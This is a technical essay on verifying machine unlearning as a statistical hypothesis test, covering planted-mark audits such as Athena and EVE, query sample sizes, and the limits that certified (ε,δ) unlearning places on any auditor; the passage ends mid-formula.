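# Unlearning verification as a hypothesis test with explicit error costs

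## What unlearning is and what an auditor must decide

Machine unlearning removes the influence of particular data from a machine-learning model after training. Cao and Yang introduced the term in 2015, and most of the early work responded to privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have companies erase their personal data, which is often called the right to be forgotten. Many researchers think this right covers trained models as well as databases, but *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) notes that this is still open to debate. Researchers have since proposed unlearning for copyrighted books, dangerous knowledge and corrupted training data.

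*Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) names three parties involved in checking whether unlearning worked: the data owner, the model provider and the auditor. The data owner asks for the removal, and the provider, which trained the model, claims to have carried it out. The auditor tests that claim and returns a yes or a no. A regulator, a hired outsider or the data owner can act as the auditor.

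An auditor has reasons not to take the provider's word. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites Everalbum and Clearview AI, which kept personal data after explicit requests to delete it. Providers may also be tempted to skip unlearning, since it tends to make a model less accurate and outsiders cannot see whether it took place. An inspector can query a database to find out whether it still holds a record, but Lin and colleagues observe that verification is only probabilistic for a model. An auditor will therefore sometimes be wrong, and it is useful to ask how often and in which direction.

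### Why deleting the record is not enough

A neural network is a large collection of numbers, its weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Training usually starts from random weights. The training program takes a small batch of examples, works out how the model's error on that batch would change if each weight moved slightly, and shifts the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

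new weights = old weights − step size × average gradient of the error over the batch

The program repeats this many times, each time starting from the weights left by the previous step. One person's photograph contributes to a shift in weights across the whole network, its effect averaged with those of the other photographs in its batch, and every later step then starts from slightly different weights. No particular weight in the finished model corresponds to the photograph, and deleting the file from disk does not change any of the weights.

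Subtraction does not fully solve the problem either. Amnesiac Machine Learning records how the data shifted the weights during training, then subtracts the shifts caused by the unwanted examples from the final weights. But those examples still influenced the final model, as Thudi, Jia and colleagues pointed out in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021). Training computed later gradients at weights that the examples had already shifted.

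Individual records differ greatly in how much they affect a model. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) uses Feldman's measure of this effect: the probability that a model gives an example its training label when the example was in the training data, minus the same probability when it was not. A photograph of a cat labeled "chair" scores high because no model would give that label without having trained on the photograph. An ordinary photograph of a cat scores near zero because a model can learn to label it from the other cats in the data. The ordinary photograph is harder for an auditor because removing it changes the model very little, which leaves little to detect.

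### The standard of comparison

The forget set is the training data to be removed, and the retain set is the training data that stays. Researchers judge unlearning against a retrained reference, a model trained from scratch on the retain set only, because the forget set cannot have affected that model's weights.

Retraining does not give a single reference model, because the starting weights and the order of the batches are random, so two runs on the same data end at somewhat different weights. Formal definitions therefore compare the probability distribution of models that unlearning might produce with the distribution of models that retraining might produce. Exact unlearning makes the two distributions identical, while approximate unlearning keeps the distance between them below some tolerance. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, allow any reasonable distance, over weights or over outputs,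 as long as the baseline is retraining on the retain set. One popular choice is (ε,δ)-certified unlearning, which guarantees that the two distributions are close in a sense borrowed from the theory of data privacy.

Retraining is the obvious way to unlearn exactly. SISA takes less compute. It splits the training data into shards, trains a small model on each and combines their answers, so a deletion request requires retraining only the models whose shards contain the deleted data. If the forget set is scattered over all the shards, the saving disappears. According to *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026), even partial retraining takes too much compute for models with billions of weights. Sharding also doesn't help a provider that trained its model without it.

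Providers of large models are therefore likely to offer approximate unlearning, which is meant to be faster than retraining. The organisers of a 2023 competition at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, cut off any entry that took more than about a fifth of the time needed to retrain (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024, *Are we making progress in unlearning?*). Common methods include further training on the retain set alone, or training in reverse on the forget set to raise the model's error on it. These methods usually come with no guarantee, so a claim that relies on one is supported only by the audit.

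### Two claims with one name

"The model has forgotten this data" can mean either that the data no longer influences the model or that the model can no longer produce certain knowledge. A model can meet either condition without meeting the other.

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues use "untraining" for removing the influence of particular training examples and "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour. In their example, the training set contains many circles and only a few stars, and the forget set contains two of the circles and one star. A model retrained without those three still classifies the two circles correctly, because it trained on many others, but it gets the star wrong. If the claim is that the examples' influence was removed, correct answers on the two circles don't indicate failure, because the retrained model gives them too. If the claim is that the concept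 of circles was removed, the auditor has to compare against a model that never trained on any circle.

Removing data therefore does not guarantee that a model will stop producing something like it. Bogen and colleagues note that a model retrained without a particular phone number may still generate it, because the model has learned from other numbers what phone numbers look like. Likewise, a provider could remove every copyrighted image of Spiderman it can find, and the new model might still draw him.

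A model that no longer gives an answer may still be influenced by the data it was meant to forget, since a filter on the outputs can block the answer without changing the weights. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) tested 12 unlearning methods for image classifiers by finding internal features specific to the supposedly forgotten class and amplifying them while the model ran. For most of the methods, the model recovered much of its ability to recognise the class. This is strong evidence that those methods hid the knowledge without erasing it, but weaker evidence that the forgotten data still influenced the model, because a model retrained without the class might also have useful features for it, learned from similar classes.

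Evaluations often confuse the two claims. A common score for language models measures how much an answer overlaps with the correct one, with lower scores counted as better. Yoon and colleagues point out that a model which refuses every question would score close to zero, the best possible score, while a retrained reference would often give partly correct answers and score worse. *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) describes a similar mismatch, in which many evaluations built to test the removal of particular data actually test whether knowledge is gone. An auditor has to decide which claim to examine before choosing a test. Most of the statistical work concerns influence, because the retrained reference gives that claim a precise meaning.

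### How a statistical test works

A statistical test compares a null hypothesis, a statement presumed true until the evidence against it is strong enough, with an alternative hypothesis. Suppose two colleagues toss a coin every day to decide who pays for coffee, always using a coin that belongs to one of them. After 20 days, the coin's owner has won 15 times. The null hypothesis is that the coin is fair, and the alternative is that it favours its owner.

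With a fair coin, the owner would win 15 or more of 20 tosses about 2.1% of the time. This is the p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null is true. It is not the probability that the coin is fair, which also depends on how common crooked coins are and what is known about the colleague.

The level of the test, α, is the largest acceptable probability of rejecting the null when it is true. The tester should fix it before looking at the results. At a level of 5%, 15 wins are enough to reject the null, but 14 are not, because a fair coin gives 14 or more wins about 5.8% of the time.

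The power of the test is the chance of rejecting the null when it is false, and it depends on how far the truth is from the null. If the coin lands the owner's way three times in four, 20 tosses produce at least 15 wins about 62% of the time, so the power against that coin is 62%. The other 38%, written β, is the chance that the test fails to detect the crooked coin. Because of this chance, a result of 14 wins would not reject the null, but it would not show that the coin is fair. More tosses would raise the power at the same level.

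### The two mistakes

An auditor faces the same kind of problem, with four possible outcomes.

| | Verdict: forgotten | Verdict: not forgotten |
|---|---|---|
| **Truth: forgotten** | Correct certification | False accusation |
| **Truth: not forgotten** | False certification | Correct accusation |

For approximate unlearning, "forgotten" in the left-hand column must mean "within an agreed distance of the retrained reference". The boundary between the two rows is undefined until someone sets that distance.

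Statisticians normally call the two mistakes a false positive and a false negative. Those names are confusing in this field because a false positive is the rejection of a true null hypothesis, and papers differ in which hypothesis they use as the null. In *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Sommer, Song and colleagues, 2020), the null is that the provider deleted the data, so a false positive means accusing an honest provider. In the NeurIPS competition, the null was that the model had trained on all the data and then gone through unlearning, and the alternative was that it had trained only on the retain set. A false positive there means mistaking an unlearned model for a retrained one, which is a false certification if the unlearning was incomplete.

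A "false positive rate" of 1% thus refers to nearly opposite mistakes in the two papers. The names in the table stay the same whichever hypothesis is the null, but the level α limits false accusation if the null is "forgotten" and false certification if it is "not forgotten". Researchers disagree about which null to use.

### What the auditor has to work with

At a minimum, an auditor can send queries to the deployed model and read its answers, as any customer could. Sommer and colleagues designed their test for this level of access. Users plant a private mark in their data before handing it over, and after asking for deletion they check whether the model still reacts to the mark. The provider must not be able to tell who is sending the queries, or it could treat them differently. The test covers only the model it queries, so a provider could pass it and still have the photographs on disk.

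An auditor who has the model's weights can look at internal layers, compute gradients, or train the model a little further. Xue and colleagues' survey includes a method that fine-tunes the model on the supposedly forgotten data and measures how far the weights move. A small movement suggests that the model had already learned the data.

Some auditors also get the model from before the unlearning and can compare its answers with those of the new one. This access carries a risk for the data owner because attackers can use the difference between the two models to infer or even reconstruct the deleted examples, as Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo note in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026).

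An auditor is in the strongest position when it can rerun training and unlearning at will. Sarmasarkar and colleagues have the auditor choose at random which of a set of candidate batches go into training, unlearn those batches, and then guess from the resulting model which ones they were. The auditor knows the right answers, so if its guesses reliably beat chance over many runs, that is evidence that the unlearning is weak. Few outsiders could demand this of a company with a very large model, and even fewer could pay for the repeated runs.

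### One released model or an algorithm

A provider might instead hand over its training log, with the batches and the weights at each step, to show that the forget set played no part. Thudi and colleagues showed that this proves little, because a batch affects the weights only through its average gradient, and different batches can have almost the same average. A provider can therefore replace every logged batch that contains the unwanted record with one that omits it and produces nearly the same step. The edited log is then consistent with a plausible training run without the record, although the model has not changed.

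Since the same weights can arise with the data or without it, Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only for an algorithm, not for a single set of weights. The weights alone therefore cannot prove unlearning, but statistical evidence is still possible because one training history can produce a given model far more often than another. For example, a model never trained on a user's data might respond to that user's private mark by chance, but it would rarely do so repeatedly.

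An auditor of one released model therefore tests whether the forget set left a trace in that model. Even thousands of queries to it examine only a single draw from the distribution, so they cannot show how the same method would behave on another run. Auditing an algorithm means testing the distribution, which requires many models. In the competition, Triantafillou and colleagues produced them by repeating unlearning and retraining with different random seeds. Their result covers one dataset and one forget set, whereas the usual definition requires the unlearned and retrained distributions to be close for every dataset and forget set.

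Auditing the algorithm also doesn't show whether the provider ran it on the model it sells. Thudi and colleagues therefore ask for both a procedure with the right properties and auditable evidence that the provider carried it out correctly. A company that had a sound unlearning method but ignored its deletion requests would pass an audit of the algorithm. Only a test of the released model, or a trustworthy record of how the company made it, could reveal that the company hadn't used the method.

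## Power and sample size in a simple test with planted marks

Sommer and colleagues were the first to frame unlearning verification as a hypothesis test, in 2020. The published version, *Athena* (Sommer, Song and colleagues, 2022), gives a formula for both error rates. The test is much like the one for the crooked coin. Each user acts as the auditor and, after requesting deletion, counts how often their private mark still works.

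### Planting the mark

In the image experiments, a mark is a set of four random pixels plus a random label. The user sets those pixels to a fixed value in half of their training images and gives each of these images the chosen label, whatever it shows. A model trained on them learns to give that label whenever those pixels have that value. Security researchers call this a backdoor. For text, the user replaces four of the last fifteen words with words of their own.

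The marks barely reduce the model's accuracy on unmarked images. On CIFAR10, a standard dataset of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, that accuracy fell from 91.03% to 90.54% when 5% of users planted marks.

After the deletion request, the user sends the model n new images carrying the mark. A hit is an answer that matches the chosen label. Two probabilities describe the test:

- q is the chance of a hit if the provider has deleted the user's data.
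- p is the chance of a hit if the provider has kept it.

With ten classes, q is usually near 10%, because a model that was not trained on the mark will still sometimes give the chosen label. The user can estimate q by testing a second mark absent from all training data, and p by querying the model before requesting deletion. If p is no higher than q, the model did not learn the mark, and the user finds this out before relying on the test.

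### From a count to a verdict

With deletion as the null hypothesis, α limits false accusation and β is the rate of false certification. Suppose that every query is independent and has the same chance r of a hit. The number of hits X then follows the binomial distribution:

P(X = k) = C(n,k) · r^k · (1 − r)^(n−k)

Here C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n queries are hits, and r equals q after deletion and p otherwise. The user accuses the provider when the hits exceed a cut-off c. To catch as many dishonest providers as possible, c should be as low as the level allows, which makes it the smallest number for which

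P(X > c, given q) ≤ α

A provider that kept the data escapes if it produces c hits or fewer, so

β = P(X ≤ c, given p) = the sum of C(n,k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n−k) over k = 0, 1, …, c

Sommer and colleagues combine the two steps in their Theorem 1. On CIFAR10 they measured q = 7.75% and p = 95.67%, and they set n = 30 and α = 0.001. An honest provider produces 2.3 hits on average, and one that kept the data produces 28.7. After a real deletion, the chance of eight or more hits is 0.16%, which is above α, and the chance of nine or more is 0.03%. The cut-off is therefore 8, and the user accuses the provider at nine or more hits. The chance that a provider that kept the data produces eight or fewer hits is about 4 × 10⁻²⁴.

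The theorem as printed has a small error. Under its rule, the test finds that the data were deleted only at counts k for which P(X ≤ k, given q) is at most 1 − α, which puts the CIFAR10 cut-off at 7 and the false accusation rate at 0.16%. The published β matches the correct cut-off of 8.

The table gives the results for all six datasets with 30 queries and α = 0.001. The β column uses the average p and q over all users, and the last column gives the false certification rate for a user who tests alone.

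| Dataset | Classes | q | p | β from average rates | False certification, single user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST (handwritten digits) | 10 | 10.98% | 95.60% | 3.2 × 10⁻²² | 2.1% |
| FEMNIST (digits, grouped by writer) | 10 | 8.48% | 99.98% | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷⁷ | 2.5% |
| CIFAR10 (photographs) | 10 | 7.75% | 95.67% | 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴ | 3.8% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 1,000 | 0.08% | 93.87% | 2.0 × 10⁻³⁴ | 0.04% |
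| AG News (news articles) | 4 | 26.49% | 95.64% | 6.6 × 10⁻¹² | 8.1% |
| 20News (newsgroup messages) | 20 | 4.54% | 75.43% | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.0% |

The last two columns differ enormously, and the last one is the better guide. A figure like 10⁻²⁴ accounts only for chance in the 30 queries and assumes the mark works 95.67% of the time, but some marks don't behave like the average. Sommer and colleagues suspect collisions, in which a user who is still in the training data happens to have planted a similar mark with the same label. A deleted user's mark then keeps working, so q is nearly as high as p and the test can't separate them. Even if this affects only a few users in a hundred, they account for almost all of the errors.

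Pooling results across users reduces false certification, since several users are unlikely to have bad marks at once. On CIFAR10, the false certification rate fell to 0.1% when two users combined their counts and below 0.001% when three did.

Most of the test's power comes from the marks. Sommer and colleagues also tried unmarked data, using the model's confidence in each answer to guess whether the example had been in the training set. With the same α and 30 queries, β was 0.949 on CIFAR10, so the test would have missed about 95% of the providers that kept the data.

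### How many queries the auditor needs

Thirty queries are plenty when p is 95%. To test weaker marks, Sommer and colleagues trained CIFAR10 models after randomly removing some of the marked images.

| Marked images removed | q | p | β with 30 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.75% | 95.67% | 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| 50% | 7.81% | 80.55% | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 70% | 9.41% | 25.15% | 0.798 |
| 90% | 9.83% | 10.12% | 0.999 |

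Losing half of the marked images makes no practical difference, but losing 70% makes the test miss a guilty provider four times in five. In the last row the power is 0.1%, the same as α, so the test flags a guilty provider no more often than an innocent one.

Incomplete unlearning could narrow the gap in the same way. The p in Athena applies to a provider that did nothing. A provider that ran a weak approximate method might leave the mark in place but cut its success rate to 30% or 15%, and an auditor would need more queries to detect this.

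A standard calculation gives the number. The share of hits in n queries has a standard deviation of √(r(1 − r)/n). The cut-off has to lie far enough above q to keep false accusations at α and far enough below p to keep false certifications at β. If the binomial distribution is replaced by the normal bell curve, these two conditions become

q + z_α · √(q(1 − q)/n) = p − z_β · √(p(1 − p)/n)

where z_α and z_β are the numbers of standard deviations that leave a share α or β in one tail of the curve. Solving for n gives

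n = [ (z_α · √(q(1 − q)) + z_β · √(p(1 − p))) / (p − q) ]²

For α = 0.001 and β = 0.05, z_α is 3.09 and z_β is 1.645. With q = 0.10, the formula gives about 71 queries for p = 0.30 and about 917 for p = 0.15. The gap p − q is squared in the denominator, so reducing it to a quarter would require sixteen times as many queries if the numerator stayed the same. The increase here is about thirteenfold because p(1 − p) is also smaller at p = 0.15.

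NIST's handbook page *Sample sizes required* uses the same approximation but notes that the true distribution is binomial. The difference affects the sample sizes here. An exact binomial calculation gives 81 queries for p = 0.30, with an accusation at 18 or more hits, and about 960 queries for p = 0.15.

| p | Queries, normal approximation | Queries, exact binomial | β with only 30 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
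| 0.30 | 71 | 81 | 59% |
| 0.15 | 917 | about 960 | 99% |

An auditor who stopped at 71 queries and tested at the 0.1% level would miss about one guilty provider in ten, twice the intended rate. The normal approximation is least accurate in the far tail of the distribution, which a test at this level depends on. The approximation can therefore mislead even though 71 queries satisfy a NIST rule of thumb, which allows it from 50 trials when the null rate is 0.1. A computer can calculate the exact sum almost instantly, so there is little reason to use the approximation except for a first estimate.

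### What "deletion confidence" means

Sommer and colleagues call 1 − β the "deletion confidence." It is the power of the test, the probability of an accusation if the provider has kept the data. They incorrectly describe it, informally, as the user's confidence that the provider has deleted the data and, in the appendix, as confidence that the provider has *not* deleted it.

The formula for β contains n, α, p and q but not the number of hits, so a user can calculate the deletion confidence before sending any queries after the deletion request. On CIFAR10, the deletion confidence is 1 − 4 × 10⁻²⁴ whether the provider's model then gives 2 hits out of 30 or 29. It therefore cannot be the probability that the provider deleted the data. That probability also depends on how many providers ignore deletion requests.

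High power still makes a pass more informative. If a test catches nearly every provider that kept the data, few of the providers that pass will have kept it, unless almost all providers cheat. With p = 0.15 and 30 queries, the power is 1%, so a pass is almost no evidence that the provider deleted the data.

### Putting the signal in the deletion request

Athena only works for people who marked their data before the provider trained on it. *EVE* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement by changing the data when the user requests deletion. The user first picks target images that the model classifies correctly but was not trained on, such as a photograph of a car. The user then makes small changes to the images to be forgotten, choosing them so that unlearning the changed images also makes the model misclassify the targets, and submits the changed images for unlearning. If the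 model then classifies the car as a bird, the user takes this as a sign that the provider ran the unlearning.

To find the right changes, the user compares two gradients. One is the direction in which unlearning the submitted images would move the weights. The other is the direction that would make the model get the targets wrong. The user adjusts the pixels step by step to minimise

1 − cosine of the angle between the two gradients

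while a cap on the size of each change keeps the images looking normal. When the two directions nearly agree, one update does both jobs. The user needs gradients for this, which means having the model's weights or building a substitute model from its answers. The user also has to know how the provider will unlearn, and Wang and colleagues assume that both sides agree on the algorithm.

The null hypothesis here is that the provider has *not* unlearned the data, so α limits false certification instead of false accusation. More precisely, the null is that the model gets the targets wrong no more often than random guessing would, a rate of e₀ = (K − 1)/K with K classes. If e is the observed share of errors in n queries, the user rejects the null when

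√(n − 1) · (e − e₀) > t · √(e(1 − e))

where t is the matching percentile of the t distribution, a slightly wider version of the bell curve for small samples. Hu, Salcic and colleagues (2022), in *Membership Inference via Backdooring*, had used the same formula with planted marks, to show that someone had trained on a person's data without permission. They used 30 queries, a common minimum for treating an average as normally distributed.

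That minimum is too small for EVE with ten classes. At the 5% level, 29 errors out of 30 are enough to pass under the formula, but a model that guessed at random would be wrong nine times in ten and make at least 29 errors 18% of the time. Only 30 errors out of 30 would meet the 5% level, with a probability of 4.2%. Under the NIST rule, this null rate also requires at least 50 queries. The same formula is conservative for the test by Hu and colleagues, where the chance rate is 10% instead of 90%. The required hit rate is about 23.3%, and guessing produces seven or more hits out of 30 only 2.6% of the time.

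This flaw probably did little harm in the experiments. A model that has not unlearned anything still classifies most of the targets correctly, so it makes far fewer than 29 errors. Wang and colleagues tested EVE on four image datasets, and after unlearning the models misclassified all of the targets. They also report that EVE is much faster, taking 3.93 seconds on CIFAR10 against 613 seconds for the planted marks of Hu and colleagues. Most of that difference arises because the 613 seconds include training the model, which the provider has to do anyway and which takes 599 seconds without marks.

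A more serious limit is that the signal shows only that the provider ran an update on the submitted images. A model could respond to that update while keeping much of what it learned from the originals. The test can also fail a provider that retrains from scratch on the retain set, which is the most thorough approach, because the provider never processes the altered images and its model still recognises the car. Wang and colleagues therefore restrict EVE to approximate unlearning.

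### What the calculations assume

Athena needs enough marks in place before training. In an EMNIST experiment with one marking user, 50 marked images gave p = 48.3% and β = 0.03 with 30 queries, while 100 gave p = 77.5% and β = 4.1 × 10⁻⁸. Xue and colleagues add that such tests usually judge a group of marked examples together and can't easily tell whether the model has forgotten one particular record. Marked images, like the cat labeled "chair", also teach the model something it could not have learned from other examples, so the test's power applies to the marks and not to the same user's ordinary photographs.

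The user must also know q fairly well, because the cut-off depends on it. Suppose a user believes that q is 7.75% and accuses the provider at nine or more hits out of 30, but similar marks from other users have pushed the true rate to 15%. The chance of accusing an honest provider is then 2.8% instead of 0.1%. Thirty queries are too few to rule out a rate of 15%, since a mark with that rate gives two hits or fewer about 15% of the time. Sommer and colleagues suggest using a high estimate of q and a low estimate of p, which makes the calculated power a lower bound.

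Independence is harder to ensure. All the queries use the same model and the same mark, and models learn a mark better in some training runs than in others. Hits therefore tend to be correlated when p and q are averages over many users or runs. If every pair of queries has correlation ρ, n queries provide about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.01, 917 queries are equivalent to about 90 independent ones, and no number of queries to that model can be equivalent to more than 100. Exceeding that limit requires more marks or more training runs.

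Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, control false positives without assuming independence. They mark a text dataset by drawing 250 word pairs at random from a large pool and editing the text so that the words in each pair appear together more often. To test a language model, they have it generate 20,000 short texts and count how many of the secret pairs appear together unusually often compared with the other pairs in the pool. If the model never trained on the dataset, its output doesn't depend on which pairs they drew. The count should then be typical of 250 pairs drawn at random from the pool, even if the generated texts resemble one another. The p-value comes entirely from the random draw, so the test needs no estimate of q either.

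Huang and colleagues used this method to detect training, and at a 5% significance level they detected it in 58 of 60 runs. They did not test unlearning, but the method would also apply to Athena. A user could draw a mark at random from 1,000 candidates and, after the deletion request, query the model with all of them. If the user's own mark had the most hits, the p-value would be 1 in 1,000, even if some candidates resembled other users' marks. At 30 queries per candidate, this would take 30,000 queries instead of 30. The random draw protects only against false accusation, and the power would still depend on how well the model had learned the mark.

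Finally, the test works only if the provider answers the auditor as it answers anyone else. Sommer and colleagues suggest using anonymous connections such as the Tor network, and propose that users work together where the service requires a login. Even then, a provider can pass a test based only on outputs without having forgotten the data. This weakens the evidence from a pass more than the evidence from a failure. A provider has nothing to gain from making a deleted mark appear to work, so 28 successes in 30 trials are strong evidence against the provider whether or not it answers honestly.

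## What certified unlearning promises, and the limit it sets on any auditor

Planted marks can test a provider that has proved nothing about its method. In certified unlearning, the provider proves that its algorithm produces models almost indistinguishable from those of a reference procedure run without the forget set. The proof covers every possible test, so it also limits how well any auditor can tell an unlearned model from a reference model.

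### The definition

Let U be the distribution of models that the unlearning algorithm produces, and R the distribution that the reference produces. The algorithm is (ε,δ)-certified if, for every set S of possible models,

U(S) ≤ e^ε · R(S) + δ

R(S) ≤ e^ε · U(S) + δ

Both lines must hold for every training dataset and every forget set no larger than an agreed size. The probabilities come from the randomness in training and unlearning, with the data fixed.

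S can stand for any property an auditor might check, such as classifying a certain photograph correctly. Suppose 20% of reference models classify it correctly. With δ = 0 and ε = 0.1, between 18.1% and 22.1% of unlearned models must do the same. With ε = 5 instead, the share could be anywhere from 0.1% to 99.5%.

The δ term allows unlearning to fail completely on rare occasions. A provider that skipped one deletion request in a hundred, at random, and retrained from scratch for the rest would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.01. So δ has to be very small, and values like 10⁻⁵ are typical.

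Unlearned weights can be close to the retrained ones and still reveal the deleted record, as Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019) explain in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*. Suppose only one training record has a certain feature. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, and retraining without that record can leave the feature's weight at exactly zero. An update that shrinks the weight to 0.001 comes very close to the retrained model, but the nonzero weight still reveals that the record was there.

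Guo and colleagues hide the leftover error under random noise, which the provider adds to the training objective from the start. To remove data, the provider takes one Newton step, which uses the slope and curvature of the error on the retain set to estimate where retraining would have ended. Guo and colleagues prove an upper limit on how far off this estimate can be. They set the noise in proportion to that limit divided by ε, so halving ε doubles the noise.

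The two inequalities come from differential privacy, a standard for data analysis that applies them to the outputs from any two datasets differing in one record. Because a model trained with differential privacy never depends much on any one record, it already meets the definition of certified unlearning for any single record, even if the provider does nothing when the deletion request arrives. But unlearning does not require differential privacy. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which answers by looking up the most similar stored example, is not differentially private, yet deleting a stored example unlearns it exactly.

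### Which reference the provider uses

Guo and colleagues use the training algorithm run from scratch on the retain set as the reference. This gives the most natural claim, but it requires the training algorithm to be random, so a provider must accept noise in its models even if nobody asks for a deletion.

*Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by changing the reference to a model trained on the retain set and then put through the unlearning algorithm with an empty forget set. Noise added during unlearning then appears on both sides of the comparison, so ordinary training can stay free of noise. The paper also shows that an algorithm given the records to remove can do better than differential privacy. For convex losses, where the error surface has a single valley, differential privacy allows about n/√d deletions from n records before test performance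 suffers noticeably, where d is the number of weights. The paper's algorithm allows about n/d^(1/4). Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, that is ten times as many deletions for a model with 10,000 weights.

The definition in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) requires only that there is some reference algorithm that takes the retain set, but not the forget set, as input. Both earlier definitions are special cases of this one.

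| Definition | Reference | What the provider can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Training from scratch on the retain set | The model is nearly indistinguishable from a retrained one |
| Sekhari and colleagues | Training on the retain set, then unlearning with an empty forget set | Nobody can reliably tell whether the provider deleted the data or never had it |
| Koloskova and colleagues | Any algorithm that sees only the retain set | The model is nearly indistinguishable from something the provider could have made without the data |

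All three definitions protect the forget set, but the broader ones guarantee less about the quality of the model. A provider could satisfy the broadest one perfectly by releasing random weights after every deletion request.

The certificate also has to name its reference model, because an auditor who uses the wrong one might accuse a provider that kept its promise. If the certificate follows Sekhari and colleagues, the unlearned model contains noise that an ordinary retrained model lacks, so an auditor could easily tell the two apart. The right comparison is with a model that has gone through the same noisy procedure.

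### The best error rates an auditor can achieve

Suppose an auditor receives one model and has to decide whether it came from the reference or from the unlearning algorithm. Take the reference as the null hypothesis, and let S be the set of models that the test rejects. Then α = R(S), and the power is 1 − β = U(S). The first line of the definition gives

1 − β ≤ e^ε · α + δ, and therefore e^ε · α + β ≥ 1 − δ

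The test accepts all other models. These have probability 1 − α under the reference and β under unlearning, so the second line of the definition gives

1 − α ≤ e^ε · β + δ, and therefore α + e^ε · β ≥ 1 − δ

Adding the two results and dividing by e^ε + 1 gives

α + β ≥ (2 − 2δ)/(e^ε + 1)

If the auditor swaps the null and alternative hypotheses, α and β trade places and each inequality becomes the other, so the limit is the same whichever hypothesis it presumes true. For comparison, a test that ignores the model and rejects at random has α + β = 1.

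The table shows what this allows at the 5% level when δ is close to zero.

| ε | Greatest possible power at α = 0.05 | Smallest possible α + β |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.055 | 0.950 |
| 0.5 | 0.082 | 0.755 |
| 1 | 0.136 | 0.538 |
| 2 | 0.369 | 0.238 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.095 |
| 5 | 0.994 | 0.013 |

At ε = 0.1, the best possible test recognises at most 5.5% of unlearned models, barely more than the share of reference models it rejects by mistake. A strong guarantee therefore rules out a powerful test. At ε = 5, the guarantee would still hold if an auditor could recognise 99.4% of unlearned models, so it is very weak. Both figures are upper limits, and models unlearned by an algorithm with a large proven ε may be much harder to recognise.

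More queries to the same model cannot raise this ceiling. Querying is a form of processing, and *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) shows that processing a random output, here the model, never makes its source easier to identify. But an auditor who can rerun the whole procedure many times can compute a lower bound on ε.

The ceiling applies only if the provider ran the certified algorithm. In the CIFAR10 test with planted marks, a model trained without the user's data gives nine or more hits out of 30 about 0.03% of the time. If the provider used an algorithm certified against retraining with ε = 1 and a negligible δ, that probability could rise to at most 0.08%. A count of 28 would therefore be strong evidence that the provider had not run the algorithm properly. An auditor of a certified provider can still look for gross failures like this, but cannot detect small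 departures from the reference. The same inequalities can also define an inspection game in which the provider decides how thoroughly to unlearn and the auditor decides how thoroughly to inspect.

Tu, Hu and Ma (2024), in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, apply the limit to attackers who try to tell forget-set examples from examples the model never saw. They measure an attacker's advantage, the difference between how often it flags the two kinds of example, and prove that under certified unlearning this is at most

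2 · (1 − (2 − 2δ)/(e^ε + 1))

An advantage can never exceed 1, so with a small δ the bound rules out nothing once ε passes about 1.1. Tu and colleagues checked their theory on differentially private models with ε = 50, 150 and 600, all far above that point. Attackers did better as ε grew, as expected, but these results cannot confirm the bound itself. Real attacks can also fall far short of the ceiling. At ε = 50, with no unlearning at all, the best attacker's advantage was only about 0.03, partly because the attacks were weak. Even without differential privacy or unlearning, the best advantage was only about 0.41, which Tu and colleagues also attribute partly to weak attacks.

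### Trade-off functions

A single pair of ε and δ is a crude summary of how hard two distributions are to tell apart. The trade-off function gives the full picture. For reference R and unlearned distribution U, it is

T(R,U)(α) = the smallest β that any test with level α can achieve

A higher curve means a harder problem. If the two distributions are identical, the curve is the straight line 1 − α, which random guessing achieves. The inequalities above put a floor under the curve:

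f(α) = max{0, 1 − δ − e^ε · α, e^(−ε) · (1 − δ − α)}

In work on differential privacy, Dong and colleagues proposed replacing this floor with any suitable curve f. Pandey, Auddy and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to unlearning in *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions*. They call an algorithm f-certifiable if its trade-off function lies on or above f at every α, whichever of the two distributions is the null. The condition must hold for every forget set up to a given size, but it may fail for a small share φ of training datasets.

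Their preferred curve comes from a simple guessing problem. Someone draws one number from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred either at 0 or at μ, and the auditor has to say which. The smallest β for each α is

G_μ(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. An algorithm with this guarantee is at least as hard to catch as the two bell curves are to tell apart. At the 5% level, the greatest possible power is 13% for μ = 0.5, 26% for μ = 1 and 91% for μ = 3. Dong and colleagues regard μ = 0.5 as reasonably private, μ = 1 as borderline and μ = 3 as offering basically no privacy.

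Translating a Gaussian guarantee into one pair of ε and δ can lose most of its strength. The exact conversion is

δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2)

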